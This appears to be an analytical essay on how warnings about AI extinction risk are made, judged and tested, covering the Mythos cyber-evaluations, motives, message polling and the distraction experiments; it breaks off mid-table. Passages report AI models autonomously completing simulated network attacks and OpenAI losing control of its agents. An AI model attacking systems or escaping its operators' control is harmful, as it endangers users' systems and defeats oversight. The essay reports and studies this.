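1. Language models produce fluent text without understanding it or being able to reason. Bender and Hanna compare them to an enormous Magic 8 Ball, the fortune-telling toy, because people phrase their input as questions and then read the output as answers.
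2. Companies claim more than this in research that outsiders can't check. OpenAI reported, for example, that GPT-4 could solve problems that were not in its training data, but refused to describe the data.
3. People who fear extinction cite this "junk science" as evidence that all-powerful machines are coming.
4. Governments then worry about imaginary machines and accept "toothless" voluntary promises from the companies, while real people suffer from wrongful arrests, wage theft and discrimination by automated systems.

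They want policy to rest on independent research into those harms. They do not say that the companies are harmless or that governments should leave them alone.

Bender and Hanna's complaint about secrecy is strong. A company that keeps its data and best models to itself is asking the public to trust its own account of them. The first step of their argument is less convincing now. By 2026 language models were finding software faults that experts had missed for decades, which is hard to reconcile with describing them as toys that give random answers. Bender and Hanna could reply that finding faults doesn't require understanding, but the AI risk argument, at least in Carlsmith's version, depends only on how well a system performs. Still, a model that is good at finding software faults is far from one that could kill everyone, and Bender and Hanna are right to warn, in the third step, against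 jumping from one to the other.

### The Mythos release

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it had trained Claude Mythos Preview and did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic, AI models could now outdo "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In a few weeks Mythos had found thousands of serious weaknesses, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in OpenBSD, an operating system famous for its security, was 27 years old and would have let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

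Anthropic gave eleven partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and more than forty other organisations access to the tool so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar one. It promised them up to $100 million in free use, after which they would pay.

Some people immediately called this marketing. It reminded Olson of GPT-2, though she admitted that nobody could judge Anthropic's warning without some insight into the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, said the caution might be justified but had "elements of a publicity stunt". On a podcast posted on 21 April, Altman called Anthropic's approach "fear-based marketing".

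A week before that podcast appeared, Altman's own company had restricted a similar product. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that only users who passed the highest level of checks could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of OpenAI's model with fewer limits on security work. On 7 May OpenAI began a limited preview of its successor, GPT-5.5-Cyber, for approved defenders of critical infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026).

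The two policies differed in ways that make this less hypocritical than it looks. OpenAI restricted a version with weaker safeguards while selling the ordinary GPT-5.5 to everyone, whereas Anthropic withheld Mythos altogether. Restricting that version would be inconsistent with believing there was nothing to be afraid of, but Altman could consistently believe that the skills were dangerous and that Anthropic was overstating the danger.

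The AI Security Institute, a British government body, soon tested the model itself with hacking exercises in which Mythos had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded in 73% of its attempts at the expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company's network that it thought would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Anthropic's next-best model.

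The simulated company had no defenders, and Mythos was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms in a real one. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended systems once inside the network, but the institute could not say whether well-defended systems would be at risk. Mythos also failed a second simulation, of industrial equipment, though The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a newer version later completed both simulations.

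Security companies disagreed about how special Mythos was. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort of AISLE reports that small, cheap models recovered much of the same analysis when he gave them the code containing the weaknesses Anthropic had publicised. Several well-known sceptics cited his result. But the small models also received detailed hints about what to look for, as *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out, and such hints make weaknesses much easier to find.

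Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* describes what happened when another security company gave several models different amounts of help with one weakness:

- With the whole file to search, as in Anthropic's method, no model correctly found the weakness.
- With only the function that contained it, they came closer, but none found it reliably.
- With a precise description of how it worked, they could find it reliably.

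Fort's result therefore shows that small models can confirm a weakness, but it gives much less evidence about whether they could have discovered it. Both companies sell security tools and had something to gain from the argument. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, which sides more with the sceptics, says that the companies' tests did not settle whether Mythos was better at turning a weakness into a working attack.

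According to Anthropic, by 22 May Mythos had listed 6,202 weaknesses as high or critical in severity across more than a thousand open-source projects. People checked 1,752 of them, nearly all at six outside security firms. They confirmed that 90.6% were real weaknesses but agreed that only 62.4% were high or critical. So more than a third of the checked findings were either less serious than Mythos had rated them or not real weaknesses, but more than a thousand were confirmed as serious. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it does not explain how it chose which findings to check first. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, had meanwhile fixed 271 weaknesses while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it found with Anthropic's earlier model.

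Anthropic's main claim, that Mythos could find serious weaknesses in important software, was true, but its lead over other companies was brief. On 13 May, the security expert Schneier (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* that the AI Security Institute had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos, and that anyone could use GPT-5.5. Anthropic may have been too cautious, OpenAI may have been too relaxed, or OpenAI's safeguards may have justified the wider access. We can't tell which from the tests, because they measured only what the models could do.

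We also can't tell from them why Anthropic made the announcement. It may have wanted to protect the world's software, impress investors or both. But the institute could check the claim without knowing the motive. Nobody can test a claim about extinction this way, so suspicion about motives matters more for such claims.

### What defenders of the warnings reply

Yudkowsky and Soares answer the charge that warnings about AI are marketing. In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that AI companies routinely play the danger down. In 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". When he testified to Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation, jobs and other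 familiar worries, but not the threat to humanity's existence. A senator read the 2015 sentence back to him and suggested that he might have had jobs in mind, and Altman talked about jobs in his reply.

This is a good example, but two weeks later Altman signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He seems to have told different audiences different things, which is a reason to distrust him as a guide to the danger. It also doesn't fit the theory that companies always exaggerate the risk or the theory that they always hide it.

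Another reply is that the warnings predate the AI business. In 2017 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued that Silicon Valley feared superintelligence because it imagined a machine that behaved like its own companies. Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018) responded that the concern came from Bostrom, an Oxford professor, and Yudkowsky, and that philosophers and scientists such as Chalmers and Hawking endorsed it before technology tycoons did. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they advised Altman and Musk against starting OpenAI. They also mention Lina Khan, who as head of the US Federal Trade Commission put the chance that AI would kill everyone at about 15%.

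None of these people had an AI model to sell, so marketing doesn't explain their views. But people without an AI product can still have an interest in warning about AI. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and their institute depends on donations from people who think the danger is serious. Campaigners would also lose their reason for employment if they concluded that AI was safe.

Defenders also say that talk of danger costs companies money, because it brings investigations and delays. In September 2026 a senator opened an investigation of OpenAI, and the company paused the training of its most capable models. But both followed incidents in which OpenAI had lost control of its agents, so they are evidence that accidents cost companies money and only weak evidence that warnings do. The New York City Council's hearing on AI risk in October is a better example, because people who had recently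 left the companies testified, but a hearing is a small burden for a company hoping to be worth a trillion dollars.

If Anyone Builds It correctly insists that a speaker's motives have no bearing on how a superintelligent machine would behave. A fire extinguisher salesman may profit from warning that a building is on fire, but that doesn't affect whether it is burning. Yudkowsky and Soares ask readers to study the arguments about AI for themselves, but readers without the time or knowledge to do so still have reason to consider who is speaking.

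### What a warning costs the speaker

When economists can't observe a speaker's sincerity directly, they can look for a costly signal, an action requiring a sacrifice that an honest person would be willing to make and a dishonest one mostly would not.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that a speaker is sincere and a 50% chance that he is only promoting his product. If speakers lose nothing by warning people, both kinds will do it. The warning is then no evidence of his sincerity, and she should stay at 50%.

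Now suppose the warning has a price, such as giving up a well-paid job. Of the sincere speakers, 80% would pay it, but only 10% of the promoters would. If this speaker pays:

chance that he is sincere = (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 89%

If he refuses, the chance that he is sincere falls to 0.10 ÷ 0.55, or about 18%. That does not prove he is a promoter, since one in five sincere speakers would also refuse, perhaps because they have children to support.

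The heads of AI companies lose almost nothing by making most of their statements, but resigning can cost an employee money. Coxon reportedly left Anthropic before his shares vested. In 2024 Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, although he expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later let him keep them, but he didn't know it would when he refused.

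How much Anthropic lost by withholding Mythos is harder to work out. It gave up sales, which counts in its favour. But the $100 million in free use was worth that much only at Anthropic's own prices, and it introduced some of the world's largest companies to a product they would later pay for. If Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve everyone, it lost even less by withholding the model. A company interested only in promotion might well have accepted that loss. Anthropic has at least kept some restrictions for longer than a publicity stunt would need. Six months later, security professionals still had to pass its checks to use its leading models, including a newer Mythos, with fewer limits on hacking.

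A sincere warning can also be inaccurate. Kokotajlo was plainly sincere, yet events were moving only about two-thirds as fast as his *AI 2027* scenario when he graded it. Suppose 60% of insiders would become alarmed if the danger were real, and 40% would become alarmed even if it were not, because they spend their days with worried colleagues. A listener who initially saw a 10% chance that the danger was real should raise that estimate only to about 14% after hearing an insider's warning, even if certain that the insider was sincere.

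### Doubt as a political tool

People who deny the danger can have interests too. Baum (2018), in *Superintelligence Skepticism As A Political Tool*, asked whether companies might use doubts about superintelligence as cigarette makers used doubts about the link between smoking and cancer. Baum, who runs an institute that studies global catastrophes, defined politicised scepticism as doubt expressed publicly for some purpose other than understanding the subject better. From the 1950s, tobacco companies encouraged people to think that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused cancer, so that governments would see no grounds for regulation. "Doubt is our product," a cigarette executive wrote in a 1969 memo. Opponents of climate policy later used the same method.

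In 2018 Baum found only hints that people were denying the risks of superintelligence out of self-interest. Some AI researchers seemed to want to protect their field's reputation, having seen funding collapse after earlier promises failed. Eric Schmidt of Google's parent company and Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook had played down the danger, and both had businesses to protect from regulation. But Baum had no proof of their motives, and of 45 projects that aimed to build AGI, only two dismissed concerns about its risks. He also noted that a company could express concern to avoid regulation, as polluters do when they advertise their love of nature, so warnings could be self-serving too.

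Baum expected a campaign to spread doubt about superintelligence to work very well if anyone tried it. Scientists outside the tobacco industry could study whether smoking caused cancer, but many of the people who know most about AI are building it. He compared this to leaving cancer research to the agronomists who grow tobacco. The uncertainty would also last longer because nobody can safely settle the question by experiment. Some AI companies also own the websites where people get their news, so they could spread doubt there.

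Baum acknowledged an important weakness in the comparison. Tobacco companies were disputing strong evidence, but no such evidence exists that superintelligence would kill everyone, so people who doubt it may be right. Accusing them of behaving like the tobacco industry assumes the claim they dispute.

### Money against regulation in 2025 and 2026

Since Baum wrote, the AI industry has begun to spend heavily on politics. In August 2025 Andreessen's investment firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other investors launched Leading the Future, a fund for influencing American elections, with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had sponsored a New York law requiring large AI developers to have safety plans. Meta set up its own funds for state elections. Anthropic, by contrast, gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates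 who favour regulating AI. That April, Fortune reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were also fighting in Illinois over who should be liable for catastrophes caused by AI.

Leading the Future and its allies have mostly spent this money arguing that a patchwork of state laws would slow American companies down, eliminate jobs and help China, which is not quite the message Baum feared. A voter could agree with all of this and still think superintelligence might kill everyone. Unlike cigarette makers, who needed people to doubt that smoking was dangerous, AI companies can oppose a law by talking about China. They might also find it awkward to pay for advertisements ridiculing a danger that their chief executives have described in public.

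The spending shows that some very rich people want fewer rules for AI, but not that anyone's doubts about superintelligence are dishonest. Andreessen was calling the fear of AI irrational in 2023, two years before he helped pay for the fund, and people often give money to causes they believe in. Bender and Hanna fit the tobacco comparison even less well, because they doubt that AI could cause extinction but want strict regulation of the companies.

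Paid doubt is doubt that a speaker would not express, or would express less strongly, without a reward. One test is whether a person's opinion changes when his interests do. LeCun said for years that language models would never reach human-level intelligence, even while he worked at Meta, which was spending billions on them. After leaving at the end of 2025, he started a company that is trying a different approach, so the same opinion now helps him raise money. Because he held it when it was inconvenient, it is probably sincere. His confidence that AI won't cause extinction is harder to judge, since it has suited both Meta and his new company.

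A better test is to compare what a company says in private with what it says in public. In 2017, the historians of science Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes did this for ExxonMobil and found that about 80% of its internal documents that took a position acknowledged that people were causing climate change, while about 80% of its newspaper advertisements on the subject expressed doubt. If an AI company's researchers were reporting a serious risk of losing control while its lobbyists told legislators that the idea was science fiction, that would be similar evidence of paid doubt. Internal messages discussing how a warning about extinction would affect the share price would likewise support the charge that such warnings are marketing.

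Company documents of this kind usually come out through leaks, lawsuits or official investigations. If OpenAI and Anthropic sell shares to the public, they will also have to tell investors about the main risks, and investors can sue if a company misleads them. Lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so a mention of extinction would mean little by itself. A warning to investors that a company's safeguards might fail would mean more if the company had already assured a legislature that they were adequate.

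## Which words and arguments have been proposed, and which have been tested

Campaigners have disagreed for more than ten years about how openly people who believe AI could kill everyone should say so. Some advise saying only what an ordinary listener can accept, while others advise stating the whole alarming claim. Both sides have argued mostly from experience and common sense. Researchers and campaign groups have recently begun to run tests, but few tests compare the two approaches directly.

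### A budget for strange ideas

In 2014 Peter Hurford, a writer in the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, told advocates that they had a set amount of "weirdness points" and should spend them wisely. This became the slogan of the cautious side. Hurford's argument is that listeners will tolerate only so much strangeness from one person. If an advocate for a treaty on superintelligence also mentions that he plans to have his head frozen when he dies, he uses up their patience on something less important. By this reasoning, MIRI and Bostrom kept a little more of their listeners' patience when they dropped the word "Singularity".

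*Weirdness points* describes a similar "idiosyncrasy budget", which a person can use up by being unconventional in dress, language and ideas at once. It also recalls the economist Robin Hanson's advice that contrarians should conform in most ways and differ in a few carefully chosen ones. But the budget may not be fixed, because a speaker who starts with something the listener already knows and cares about may earn enough goodwill to raise a stranger subject later.

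The advice to keep quiet about strange ideas is easy to follow when the idea is a side issue, such as cryonics. It is harder to follow when the idea is the whole message, because an advocate who doesn't mention extinction leaves out her reason for speaking.

MIRI (2024) had often heard that it should save up its credibility and avoid being weird, and it rejected the advice in its communications strategy. It wants governments to shut down the development of the most advanced AI worldwide until people know how to build superintelligence safely. It gave three reasons for saying so bluntly:

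- Many other organisations already take the diplomatic route. MIRI says that many of their staff agree with it in private and give a weaker version in public.
- Audiences are numb to ordinary political talk and know when someone is manipulating them.
- The measures MIRI wants are so drastic that only the full argument could persuade anyone to take them.

MIRI thought the last reason was probably the most important, which shows that the two sides disagree partly about policy rather than psychology. A voter who believes only that AI needs better safeguards has good reason to support safety tests but none to support a worldwide halt. Moderate wording may therefore work for campaigners with moderate demands but not for those who, like MIRI, want a halt.

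A blunt group could also make moderate groups look reasonable, or make the whole cause look extreme. In experiments on animal rights and climate campaigns, Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) found that people supported a moderate group more when another group in the movement used radical tactics, such as destroying property. Radical demands alone did not have this effect. MIRI makes radical demands by conventional means, so these experiments give little reason to expect that it helps its moderate allies.

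MIRI accepted that people might ignore it or stop inviting it in the short term, and said the effect of its interviews and articles was hard to measure. It also planned a short book for general readers, which became Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The book reached the New York Times bestseller list, and Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, endorsed it. In the Guardian, David Shariatmadari found its case clear but hard to accept. In The Atlantic, the science writer Adam Becker judged Yudkowsky and Soares earnest but wrong. Becker's verdict fits MIRI's hope that bluntness would at least earn it a reputation for honesty, but it also shows that a reader can think MIRI is honest without accepting its argument. Neither the sales nor the reviews show whether the blunt wording helped, because there is no cautiously worded edition to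 compare with.

### Familiar dangers, detailed scenarios and films

Some proposed wordings are meant to make the claim seem less strange without weakening it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research and campaign group, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", like pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement mentioned extinction openly but put it beside dangers that governments already take seriously. It included no estimate of how likely extinction is and no specific measures to prevent it, so people who disagreed about both could sign.

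Kestin and Soares report that 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with the statement in a YouGov poll that July. The AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, commissioned the poll. To find out whether the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war helped, a pollster would have to show some voters a version without it. The comparison might put some people off, since pandemics and nuclear weapons have already killed people and superintelligence has not.

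The statement did not produce lasting public interest. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) used Google data to show that searches for "AI extinction" peaked when the statement appeared, but from a very low base. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. However, searches mostly follow the news, and people can support a policy without looking it up.

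Other advocates write detailed scenarios, such as *AI 2027*, to help readers picture how a catastrophe might happen. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that this works on most people. They argue that readers who underestimate exponential growth will find the speed of events unrealistic and dismiss the story. Research on the conjunction fallacy suggests the opposite, since added detail tends to make a story more believable. Nobody has settled the question by giving some readers an AI scenario and others only the argument.

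Ashkinaze and colleagues found a different problem in their experiments with personal stories about cuts to science funding and an attack on satellites. When they asked participants what had gone wrong, 13% of the answers about failures in the science experiment described focusing on a personal predicament and losing sight of the policy behind it. They conclude that a more specific story is not always more credible, and cite earlier research in which stories changed attitudes best when they stayed connected to believable, typical causes. Readers might be frightened by a scenario about one family's last week without learning why the machine attacked.

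Advocates also disagree about films. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that popular stories distract people from what AI can currently do. One remarked that vivid thought experiments make superintelligence easy to talk about, but don't make it the greatest risk. Trippenbach and colleagues accept that films such as *The Matrix* help people imagine losing control of AI, but worry that the heroes and killer robots make a takeover seem like something from a superhero film. These are reasonable guesses, but at least one campaign script has since mentioned Hollywood openly, and the results don't suggest that this did much harm.

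### What one talk changed

The only detailed figures on how people respond to the blunt argument come from the Harvard event on 11 March 2026. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, then answered questions, first from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 minutes, and then from the audience. Kestin had collected objections beforehand. He asked, for example, whether language models might be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI because they learn from human writing.

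Of about 180 people who attended, 89 completed a survey both before and after. They estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power by choosing one of seven ranges. They were told to assume that nobody seriously interfered with AI companies, so their estimates exclude the chance of governments stepping in. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

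| How much they had already heard | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, although 61% of the audience did not change their answers. This shift only required enough people to cross the 60% boundary, so it does not necessarily mean a rise of twenty points. The share who strongly agreed with the 2023 statement rose from 73% to 85%, and people became more confident in their estimates.

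People chose to attend, so the audience probably included few listeners whom blunt wording might drive away. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed with the statement. Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second, perhaps because they left early or lost patience. If none of them changed their minds, the average rise across everyone who answered the first survey was about 4 points instead of 6.

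The survey also had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions without hearing the talk. Some of the audience may have raised their estimates because they could tell what the speaker hoped for, although the survey was anonymous. Soares also co-wrote the paper about his own talk. Even so, an hour of argument probably changed some people's estimates.

Kestin and Soares take the rise in confidence as a sign that people were updating their beliefs, but newcomers often become more confident after hearing a fluent speaker, whether or not he is right. Only two of the ten self-described experts changed their answers, and both lowered them. These numbers are too small to show that knowledge protects people from the argument. A useful next experiment would randomly assign newcomers to hear a blunt talk, a moderate one, or one by a good sceptic.

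### Jobs and children against extinction

Many campaigners now think they should begin with harms that people already recognise. Trippenbach and colleagues make the most detailed case for this. They are advocates from the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They want the public to press governments for rules that would reduce every kind of AI risk, including extinction.

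A survey on 20 and 21 October 2025 tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Respondents saw four messages at a time and chose the most and least compelling. They had to think about what would make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each person did this 15 times, so they saw each message about three times. A message scored well if people often chose it as the most compelling and seldom as the least.

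Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Those about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk last overall. It came last or second to last in most demographic groups but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that it was the worst theme in every group.

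This method shows which messages people prefer but doesn't measure how well any of them works. Someone who found all 18 convincing would still have had to mark some as least compelling, as would someone who found them all silly. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real scored so low that it pulled down the score for the whole mental health theme, while the other two messages in that theme averaged about zero. Poorly chosen messages could have lowered the score for existential risk in the same way.

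The result can be reconciled with the Future of Life Institute poll, in which human extinction was among the highest-rated reasons for not developing advanced AI. People in that poll rated each reason separately, so they could rate extinction highly without rating jobs lower. The question was also about advanced AI, and losing a job may seem a weak reason to forbid a superintelligence. The same people could sensibly choose jobs if asked what would get them to write to a politician about AI.

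Even the jobs message may not lead to action. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. The messages about children had more consistent scores, and participants kept returning to teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots.

Trippenbach and colleagues expect public anger about chatbots and suicide to help protect against extinction indirectly. The anger might lead to compulsory safety tests, outside audits and legal liability for AI companies, and governments could later use the same rules against larger dangers. They admit that politicians might instead stop at age limits for chatbots. The plan also does little to advance the worldwide halt MIRI wants, because it gives nobody a reason to support one.

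Critics object to the testing itself. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng writes that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he deeply disagrees with them. He is more troubled by organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn it against AI. He describes a large British study in which warnings of extinction "largely failed", while messages about AI-enabled warfare and environmental damage worked better. He expects a flood of messages on those two subjects.

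His objection is somewhat convincing when applied to a campaigner who talks about electricity use only because messages about extinction tested badly. A listener who found out would have reason to doubt everything else the campaigner said, much as MIRI warned. The objection is less convincing when applied to someone who worries about both and begins with the one that people understand. Companies also test their advertisements, so campaigners who refused to test anything would be at a disadvantage.

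### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think that warnings of extinction do damage even when they persuade people. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct this "distraction argument" from newspapers, blogs and interviews. It says that talk of extinction has four effects:

1. It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
2. It lets technology executives dominate debates about policy, where they ask to regulate themselves.
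3. It helps companies keep public discussion on the future.
4. It leads politicians to write laws for systems that do not exist yet.

One argument is that while people debate superintelligence, nobody deals with the harm AI is already doing through misinformation, biased decisions and invasions of privacy. People can accept this argument and still believe that extinction is possible. A parliament has limited time, and the more of it goes to superintelligence, the less is left for problems such as a system that wrongly refuses people benefits.

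*Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that took this position, calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. A committee of the British House of Lords also warned that exaggerated fears must not distract policymakers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* extends the complaint to poorer countries. It argues that wealthy groups in the global North overlook people who are already suffering when they treat extinction as the most important risk. It also mentions the misinformation that spread in Kenya before chatbots existed.

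Part of the argument is about what happens in people's heads, and researchers can test that part. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total:

| Start date (2024) | Participants |
|---|---|
| 1 February | 3,000 Americans |
| 21 May | 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons |
| 13 June | 4,800 Americans |

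The researchers randomly assigned people to read five news headlines with short introductions about extinction, present harms or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. To keep the style consistent across topics, the researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times. They then asked participants what AI could cause and, in the later experiments, how likely and how serious each outcome would be.

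Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not consistently make people worry less about present harms. In the first experiment, readers of these headlines rated AI as more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points. The increase in the third experiment was smaller and could have been due to chance. Whatever they had read, people thought present harms were more likely than existential ones.

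One result supported the critics, but it did not replicate in a larger sample. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would be less serious if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would usually look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the result narrowly missed the threshold for significance. When they repeated the question with more people, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, small enough to be chance.

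Their article's title is a little stronger than its evidence. In the text, they conclude only that they found no consistent evidence of distraction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further, saying that the common claim of distraction "simply is not true". But the experiments measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. They can't show what years of such headlines do, or how journalists, charities and ministers divide their time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that the experiments count against the idea that individuals are simply distracted, but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

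There is only indirect evidence about institutions. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works for the Future of Life Institute, point out that California's governor signed several laws against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the bill about catastrophic risks. President Biden's order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues cite an analysis by Grunewald, who found that organisations working on present harms continued to receive funding and that searches for AI ethics had stayed level or risen. These examples show that governments have not ignored present harms, but not how much more governments would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction.

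Swoboda and colleagues concede that there could be some trade-off. For example, a regulator worried about bias might want a company to clean up its training data, which would do little to stop a superintelligence. Other measures, such as outside audits, could help with both problems.

### An incident in place of an argument

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gave advocates a real case to cite, so they no longer had to ask people to imagine the whole scenario.

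Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives the best evidence so far of how people react to AI company leaders' warnings of catastrophe. Engagious, an American research firm, held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who turned a dial up or down as they listened to a script. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script said people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Anthropic's head Dario Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

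For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple account of the Hugging Face attack. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says that people stopped dismissing future dangers as implausible fearmongering. Most had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified. The new script also admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction. People responded by naming films and television programmes, including *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, but still took the danger seriously.

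So the incident may have persuaded some people whom a warning had not. But the failed warning appealed to the authority of three rich male executives rather than arguing step by step about what a superintelligence would want. Engagious also made other changes to the script between rounds, such as replacing a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising. It did not assign people at random to the two versions, and it published no group sizes or scores. The improvement could have come from the incident, from removing the executives or from the other changes.

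National polls can't separate these causes either. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that in an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll taken after the attack, 73% of Americans saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, while 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. That gap makes sense, because the attack is direct evidence of hacking and much weaker evidence of extinction. But without results for the same question from before July, nobody can tell how much of the 73% is due to the attack.

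Americans had already been turning against AI. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* describes a Gallup and Bentley University survey in which the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year. Quinnipiac's repeated question about daily life showed a similar rise before the attack and none after it. If most people, like most in the focus groups, had not heard of Hugging Face, the attack is unlikely to have changed many minds by itself.

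When MIRI decided not to build demonstrations of frightening AI abilities, it said that the abilities it fears most can't appear in a demonstration until it is too late to stop them. Incidents have the same limit, so an advocate who describes the Hugging Face attack still needs an argument connecting it to extinction. Without one, listeners may decide that AI risk means hacking and that better computer security would solve it.

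### Fear, and something to do about it

Public health campaigns have long used frightening messages against smoking, drunk driving and disease. In *Appealing to Fear*, Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015) pooled experiments on such messages, which had more than 27,000 participants in total. On average, the messages changed attitudes, intentions or behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations, a modest effect. They worked better when they also told people how to reduce the danger. An earlier meta-analysis by Witte and Allen (2000) found that messages changed behaviour most when they combined strong fear with a remedy people believed in. Strong fear without such a remedy produced the most defensive reactions, such as denying the danger or refusing to think about it.

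Psychologists distinguish between believing that a remedy works and believing that you can carry it out. A smoker can believe both about quitting. The remedy in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is for nobody to build superhuman AI. A reader may believe that this would work, but she can't do it herself. She can write to a politician, but that reduces the risk from AI much less than quitting reduces a smoker's risk.

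Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings of extinction fail for a related reason. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that people reminded of death defend themselves by clinging to what they already believe. On this view, the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book attracts attention and then makes most people look away. They acknowledge that they are inferring this from research on other subjects. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening messages backfired overall, which is a reason to doubt that the effect is as strong as Trippenbach and colleagues suggest. But the experiments behind that finding were mainly about dangers that individuals could act to avoid.

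The Engagious script ended by proposing specific government measures, including official tests of AI systems, compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" that companies could use in a crisis. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" in general. In the first round, people had supported the measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners who want only these measures may not need to frighten people.

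Several people still doubted the remedies would work. Some liberals expected companies to break the rules or the government to enforce them badly, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that American rules would do nothing to restrain China, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

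## How speakers can make their claims checkable

Listeners need information they can check to find out whether a warning is right, and speakers decide how much of it to provide. Better wording can make a warning easier to accept, but it doesn't help listeners check it.

Baum (2018) gave an early list of remedies in *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*, a companion to his paper on doubt as a political tool. He borrowed much of it from research on global warming because, as he explained in his institute's *October Newsletter*, researchers had studied the climate debate in great detail, while hardly anyone had studied the debate about AI.

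### Why Baum puts prevention first

Baum would rather stop a false claim from spreading than correct it later, because people keep using information they know is false. In the kind of experiment he describes, people read that volatile chemicals caused a fire and then learn that there were no such chemicals. They can repeat the correction accurately but still blame the chemicals when they retell the story.

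| Strategy | Purpose | What Baum bases it on |
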